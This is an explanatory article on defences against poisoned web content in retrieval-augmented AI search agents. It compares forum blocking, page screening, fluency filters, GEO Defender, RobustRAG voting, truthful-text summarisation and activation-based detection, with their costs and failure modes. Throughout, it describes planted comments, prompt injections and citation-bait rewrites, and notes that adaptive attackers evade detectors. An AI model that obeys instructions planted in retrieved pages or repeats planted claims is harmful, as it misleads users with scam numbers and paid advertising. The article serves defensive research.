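The bluntest defence against planted comments is to ignore every site where the public can comment. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech tested this on Co-STORM, one of the three agents they had attacked. They ran their 176 questions with and without a block on eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. The block necessarily stops attacks that rely on comments on those platforms, because the agent never sees them.

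Co-STORM did not search for replacements, so it retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. Its reports shrank from 547 words to 514. A small model graded the reports from 1 to 5 on coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average fell only from 4.30 to 4.26.

The researchers state in their abstract that blocking degrades the reports, but a drop of 0.04 is weak evidence for that. They argue that the grades don't measure what is lost, because the grades mostly reflect how well the model writes. A report on brunch in Detroit might read just as well without any diners' opinions. People who wanted first-hand advice would be better judges, but the researchers did not ask any.

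Blocking also does nothing about false claims on personal websites, such as the hot-dog ranking, or on hacked pages of trusted sites.

### Checking each page

A more selective defence has a model read each page and judge whether someone is trying to manipulate the answer. Zhang and colleagues calculated that screening every retrieved page would add 33% to 61% to the number of model calls an agent makes, while screening only user-generated pages would add 7% to 11%. The bill might grow by a smaller percentage, since a call that reads a 25-word snippet should cost less than one that writes a report. They did not measure how many planted comments the screening would catch.

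A small program trained for the task would be cheaper to run, but it would need labelled examples of planted and genuine comments, and attackers could change their style after each update. It would also make mistakes, because a genuine post that praises a restaurant by name looks much like a planted one.

Fluency filters take even less computing. They measure a text's perplexity, meaning how surprising its words are to a language model, and reject text that scores too high. This can catch the gibberish that some attackers put at the start of a text so that a retriever will select it. But the Cornell comments were ordinary sentences written by a model. When the researchers compared 300 snippets containing them with 300 clean ones of similar length, the planted text was more fluent, so a normal filter would have rejected forum users' clumsy writing and kept the advertising.

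Reversing the filter to reject fluent text barely helps. The researchers tried three fluency measures and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen planted snippet as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best measure reached 0.675.

A broader comparison, *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), also found that such filters generally miss sophisticated planted text. Systems that make the model reason about unreliable passages did well against attacks meant to stop it from answering. On one collection, they cut the success rate of one such attack from 87% to 1%. They were less effective against attacks meant to produce a particular wrong answer. TrustRAG, which combines filtering with changes to how the model answers, did best overall, but its protection was limited.

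### Pages written to attract citations

Checking for false claims or hidden instructions does not help against a page that contains neither. In malicious GEO, an attacker may keep a page's facts and rewrite it in the style that models like to cite. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, propose a defence called GEO Defender for this case. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who studied document position.)

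The first part of GEO Defender retrains the reranker, the model that selects which pages the answering model receives. Each training example contains an honest page, a GEO rewrite of it and another honest page on the same question. The reranker learns to rank both honest pages above the rewrite, and a further term in the training objective limits how much it changes the order of the honest pages.

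The second part is a list of plain-language rules about which sources to rely on. The answering model answers some practice questions. Another model then compares the cases where the answering model avoided the rewritten page with those where it used that page or ignored too much honest evidence, and adds, refines, merges or deletes rules. Some rules describe warning signs, and others describe honest pages that merely look suspicious. The finished list goes into the answering model's instructions, so the defence also works with closed models.

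Li and colleagues built the defence from only 36 examples and tested it on 616 others. Each test question came with ten pages, one of which they rewrote using one of seven GEO methods, and the model read the top five. An attack counted as successful if the answer used the rewritten page as a source. Across five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the defence cut the average success rate from 50.32% to 6.20%. A fluency filter left the rate at 50.03%, and a fixed warning about manipulated sources lowered it only to 46.98%. The defence also worked on the four GEO methods missing from its training examples, though less consistently on two of them.

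The undefended rate of 50.32% overstates the harm, because the models would probably have used some of these pages even if nobody had rewritten them. The defence might also remove an accurate page from almost all answers if its publisher had hired a GEO firm to polish it.

To check whether the defence also suppressed other pages, the researchers compared the use of honest evidence with its level when no page had been rewritten. On average, defended answers kept 94.12%, more than the 87.80% without a defence. But two models pushed the average up by using more honest evidence than in the clean test, and the other three kept about 87%. The two parts of the defence also had very different costs on GPT-5.5:

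| Defence | Answers using the rewritten page (%) | Honest evidence kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.45 | 89.66 |
| Reranker only | 10.06 | 98.79 |
| Rules only | 10.39 | 77.99 |
| Both | 5.03 | 86.68 |

The reranker alone gave most of the protection and kept almost all the honest evidence. Adding the rules halved the remaining attacks but also made the model rely less on honest pages. None of the seven GEO methods was designed to get past this defence, so an attacker who could test pages against it might do better.

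### One vote per page

The defences so far try to recognise bad pages. A system can instead accept that it will miss some and limit the damage each can do. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this called RobustRAG. The model answers the question separately from each passage, and the system then combines the answers. A page that tells the model to ignore all other sources, or describes them as outdated, can affect only the answer drawn from that page, because the model never reads the others alongside it.

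For a multiple-choice question, the system takes a vote. Suppose the leading answer has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$. An attacker who edits *m* passages can at worst move *m* votes from the first to the second, so the result is safe if

$$n_1-m>n_2+m,\qquad\text{or}\qquad n_1-n_2>2m.$$

If ten passages split 7 to 3, editing one changes the vote to 6 to 4, and the leading answer still wins. Editing two produces a 5–5 tie, so the guarantee covers only one edit. An attacker who instead plants a new passage pushes the lowest-ranked one off the list. If the dropped passage supported the leading answer, the vote becomes 6 to 4, as with an edit, but if it supported the runner-up, the vote stays at 7 to 3.

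The guarantee holds whatever the attacker writes and however much they know about the system. The evidence for most other defences covers only the attacks that have been tried against them.

Written answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one, so repeating a name on one page adds nothing. With ten answers and the researchers' settings, a keyword must appear in at least two answers to be kept. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. A second version, for longer text, builds the answer one word at a time by adding up the probabilities that the model gives to the next word based on each passage separately.

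Xiang and colleagues tested keyword voting on Google results, using ten passages per question, one of them planted. On short-answer questions about recent news, Mistral-7B was right 69% of the time with ordinary RAG and no attack. A PoisonedRAG text cut its accuracy to 16% and produced the attacker's answer 80% of the time. With keyword voting, accuracy under attack was 72% and the attacker's answer appeared 15% of the time.

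The researchers could prove for a smaller share of questions, 38%, that no single planted passage would make the answer wrong. On multiple-choice questions, where votes are easier to count, the share was 71%. The defended system took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long to answer. The slowdown was less than tenfold because each call reads one passage instead of ten.

### Where voting fails

Long answers are a problem for voting because each detail may come from only one or two pages. When Llama-2-7B wrote short biographies without any attack, keyword voting lowered their quality score from 71.8 to 62.2 out of 100, while the word-by-word version lowered it only to 70.6. Voting would probably do more harm to a report on brunch in Detroit, since honest diners recommend different restaurants. A rule that drops the planted name because only one page mentions it would also drop many real ones. Voting also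 works poorly for questions that no single page can answer, such as those that need a name from one page and a date from another.

RobustRAG's vote may also be small, because it ignores passages that do not address the question, and often only a few do. If only two honest pages answer the question, an attacker who changes the answer on one of them produces a tie.

Voting can also fail when sources share an error. If seven pages repeat the same mistaken press release, the error wins the vote over three accurate pages without any attack. The guarantee only limits how far an attacker can change the vote, so it does not help when the original majority is wrong.

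Finally, the method depends on honest pages outnumbering planted ones. Xiang and colleagues' guarantee falls to zero when five of the ten passages are planted. They consider one planted page realistic for web search, because an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results. That is too optimistic for some subjects, since scammers had manipulated every source behind one of the fake airline numbers.

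*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also notes that RobustRAG weakens as the number of planted texts grows. It argues that companies would do better to trace the texts behind a bad answer than to build increasingly elaborate defences. Tracing could help remove a scam phone number from future answers, but it would not protect the first person who calls that number.

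### Newer ways to use agreement

Later methods also compare pages but count agreement differently. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) also answers from each page separately. A second model then checks every pair of answers for a contradiction, and the system keeps the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages. In the 5–5 tie, it would keep the set with the top-ranked page. That helps if the search engine ranks honest pages first, but it also helps an attacker who has pushed a page to the top. Xiang and colleagues left ranking out of their method because attackers can manipulate rankings.

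*PRA-RAG* (2026) limits how far planted passages can move the overall meaning of the retrieved text. It also requires a minimum level of accuracy, so a system cannot look safe by refusing to answer. It does not focus on prompt injection. *RAGSentinel* (2026) removes passages that are outliers in a second model's internal representations. Its guarantee assumes that most passages are not planted, and its tests assume that the attacker cannot query the second model.

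*GuardRAG* (2026) treats agreement in almost the opposite way. It groups passages by meaning and removes groups that look coordinated, without extra model calls. This could help against a batch of planted pages, but it works poorly when the search returns only one or two of them. It may also delete honest pages that agree because they are right. Five similar pages about an internet provider's data cap could be five accurate reports or five paid posts, and the text alone may not show which. Outside information, such as the posting history of the accounts behind them, could help.

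### Scoring sources against each other

A vote on the whole answer wastes information, because a page can be right about a provider's price and wrong about its data cap. Truthful Text Summarization (TTS), a method from Jiang and colleagues, compares sources claim by claim. It first splits the sources at random into two groups. The model summarises each group and breaks the summary into single claims. It then records whether each source in the other group supports, contradicts or does not mention each claim, so no source can influence the claims used to test it.

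Counting agreement alone would reward sources that agree with everything or reject everything. TTS therefore subtracts the agreement that would occur between unrelated claims:

$$\text{score}=\Pr(\text{agree on the same claim})-\Pr(\text{match on different claims}).$$

If half the claims are true and two careful sources judge all of them correctly, the sources always agree about the same claim. One source's verdict on a claim matches the other's verdict on an unrelated claim half the time, by chance. The score is the first rate minus the second, or 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Two sources that reject every claim also always agree, but they match just as often on unrelated claims, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. TTS removes sources that score below a threshold and writes a new summary from the rest.

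Jiang and colleagues tested TTS on about 1,100 questions from Natural Questions and 1,299 from ClashEval. Each question came with four good sources, one short but correct source, one deceptive source and one containing a prompt injection. On Natural Questions, ordinary summaries gave the right answer 25.1% of the time. Keeping only the claims that most sources supported raised this to 38.6%, and TTS raised it to 72.3%. On ClashEval, TTS raised accuracy from 15.6% to 77.1%.

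These conditions favoured TTS. The four good sources were paraphrases of a single reference passage, so they agreed far more than separate web pages usually do. TTS gave the short source an average score below the threshold in both collections, even though the source's answer was correct.

A small test with real web pages was less clear-cut. It used 43 questions, with prompt injections added to some of the inaccurate pages. Accuracy rose from 46.3% to 65.9%, a gain of about eight questions. TTS scored pages with injected instructions well below the honest ones, but it was much worse at separating out pages that only made false claims. These deceptive pages averaged 0.047, almost the same as the lowest-scoring group of honest pages, at 0.049.

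The extra processing costs about $0.07 per question, or $70,000 for a million questions. Jiang and colleagues suggest running it on a sample of questions and using the results to build a reputation for each source.

They also tested TTS against a group of four sources that rejected every claim. A majority rule gave those four the highest scores, and only 9.5% of the answers were right. TTS scored them near zero, and 74.2% of the answers were right, though with a lower threshold than in the main tests. But the pages in a paid campaign would agree with honest sources on most points and make the same false claim about one product, so their agreement would look informative.

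The method's mathematical guarantees assume that sources don't copy each other's errors. Jiang and colleagues suggest removing near-duplicates first, and a model trained to discount repetition might also help, but a campaign can reword its articles. The researchers acknowledge that their method has no basis for favouring one source over ten equally credible sources that contradict it. A reputation score could give a regulator's page more weight than ten anonymous posts, but someone would have to decide which sites deserve a high score.

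### Checking the answer

If planted text gets past these defences, the system can still check the answer before the user sees it, but a check for unusual reports would not catch the poisoned ones that Zhang and colleagues studied. They compared each successfully poisoned report with a clean report on the same question, using a measure of similarity in meaning on which identical texts score 1. The pairs averaged between 0.86 and 0.89 for the three agents, higher than the averages of 0.72 to 0.80 for pairs of clean reports on the same topic.

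The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the clean pairs answered differently worded questions. Two clean reports on the same question would be a better baseline. The conclusion probably still holds, since one invented restaurant changes only a sentence or two of a long report. In real use, the defender also wouldn't have a clean copy for comparison.

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) instead checks for poisoned answers using the model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes text. It records the activations at the last token of the input, just before the answer begins. A small neural network, trained on examples of correct and poisoned answers, compares this pattern with about 100 labelled ones and gives it the label of the closest match.

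In tests on five models and three question sets, RevPRAG caught 97% to 99.9% of poisoned answers. It wrongly flagged about 1% or 2% of correct answers in most tests, but up to 7.5% with some combinations of model and retriever. It also worked when only one of the five retrieved texts was planted. Each check took about 0.002 seconds, far less time than another call to a language model.

If poisoning is rare, even a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 answers are poisoned, and the detector catches 98% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 98 poisoned answers and 999 clean ones, so only about one warning in eleven would be right. At a 7.5% false-alarm rate, it would wrongly flag nearly 7,500 answers. Tan and colleagues used equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples in their timing test, a mix that is unlikely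 in a real service.

The planted texts in their experiments may also have been easy to spot. An ordinary text classifier that looked only at the retrieved passages caught 95% to 98% of them, though usually with more false alarms. The language models tested were small and old, and the largest was Llama-2-13B. RevPRAG also needs access to the model's internals, so OpenAI or Google could use it on their own models, but a company that rents a model through an API could not. It only flags an answer, so the system must still search again, warn the user or refuse.

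### Comparing the defences

The table lists the main defences in the order in which a system would use them.

| Defence | Attack it stops | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking forums | Comments on the listed sites | Fewer sources and less first-hand advice | Personal websites and hacked official pages |
| Screening with a model | Unmeasured in the Cornell tests | 33% to 61% more model calls | Honest praise can look like advertising |
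| Fluency filter | Garbled text | Loses clumsy but honest posts | Fluent planted text |
| GEO Defender | Pages rewritten to attract citations | A retrained reranker; some models use less honest evidence | Doesn't target false claims; may demote polished honest pages |
| RobustRAG | False claims or instructions on a few pages | 1.16 to 3.65 times slower; weaker long answers | Shared errors, or as many planted pages as honest ones |
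| TTS | Instructions and isolated false claims | About $0.07 per question; can drop short honest sources | Several pages with the same false story |
| RevPRAG | Answers based on planted text | About 0.002 seconds, plus access to the model's internals | False alarms; flags an answer without correcting it |

The numbers can't be used to rank the defences, because the studies used different attacks, models and definitions of success. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey that includes 47 entries on defences against poisoning, prompt injection and related failures, finds that researchers seldom report the costs on a shared scale. Defences that appear to work also often fail when attackers adapt to them. In one case, an attacker with full access to the system got up to about 96% of planted documents past a detector.

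A defence can also cause new errors even as it lowers the attack success rate. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) ran the same questions with and without planted text, and with and without a defence. Some defences prevented attacks on certain questions but caused the attacker's answer to appear on others where it had been absent. One possible reason is that a filter removes an honest passage and leaves fewer to contradict the planted one.

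If an attack succeeds on 50 of 100 questions without a defence and on 20 with it, the defence may have prevented 30 attacks, or it may have prevented 35 and caused 5 false answers that would not have occurred without it. The attack's success rate is 20% in both cases. Dahal and Xiong also found that the ranking of defences could change depending on whether a test counted every mention of the attacker's answer or only answers that endorsed it.
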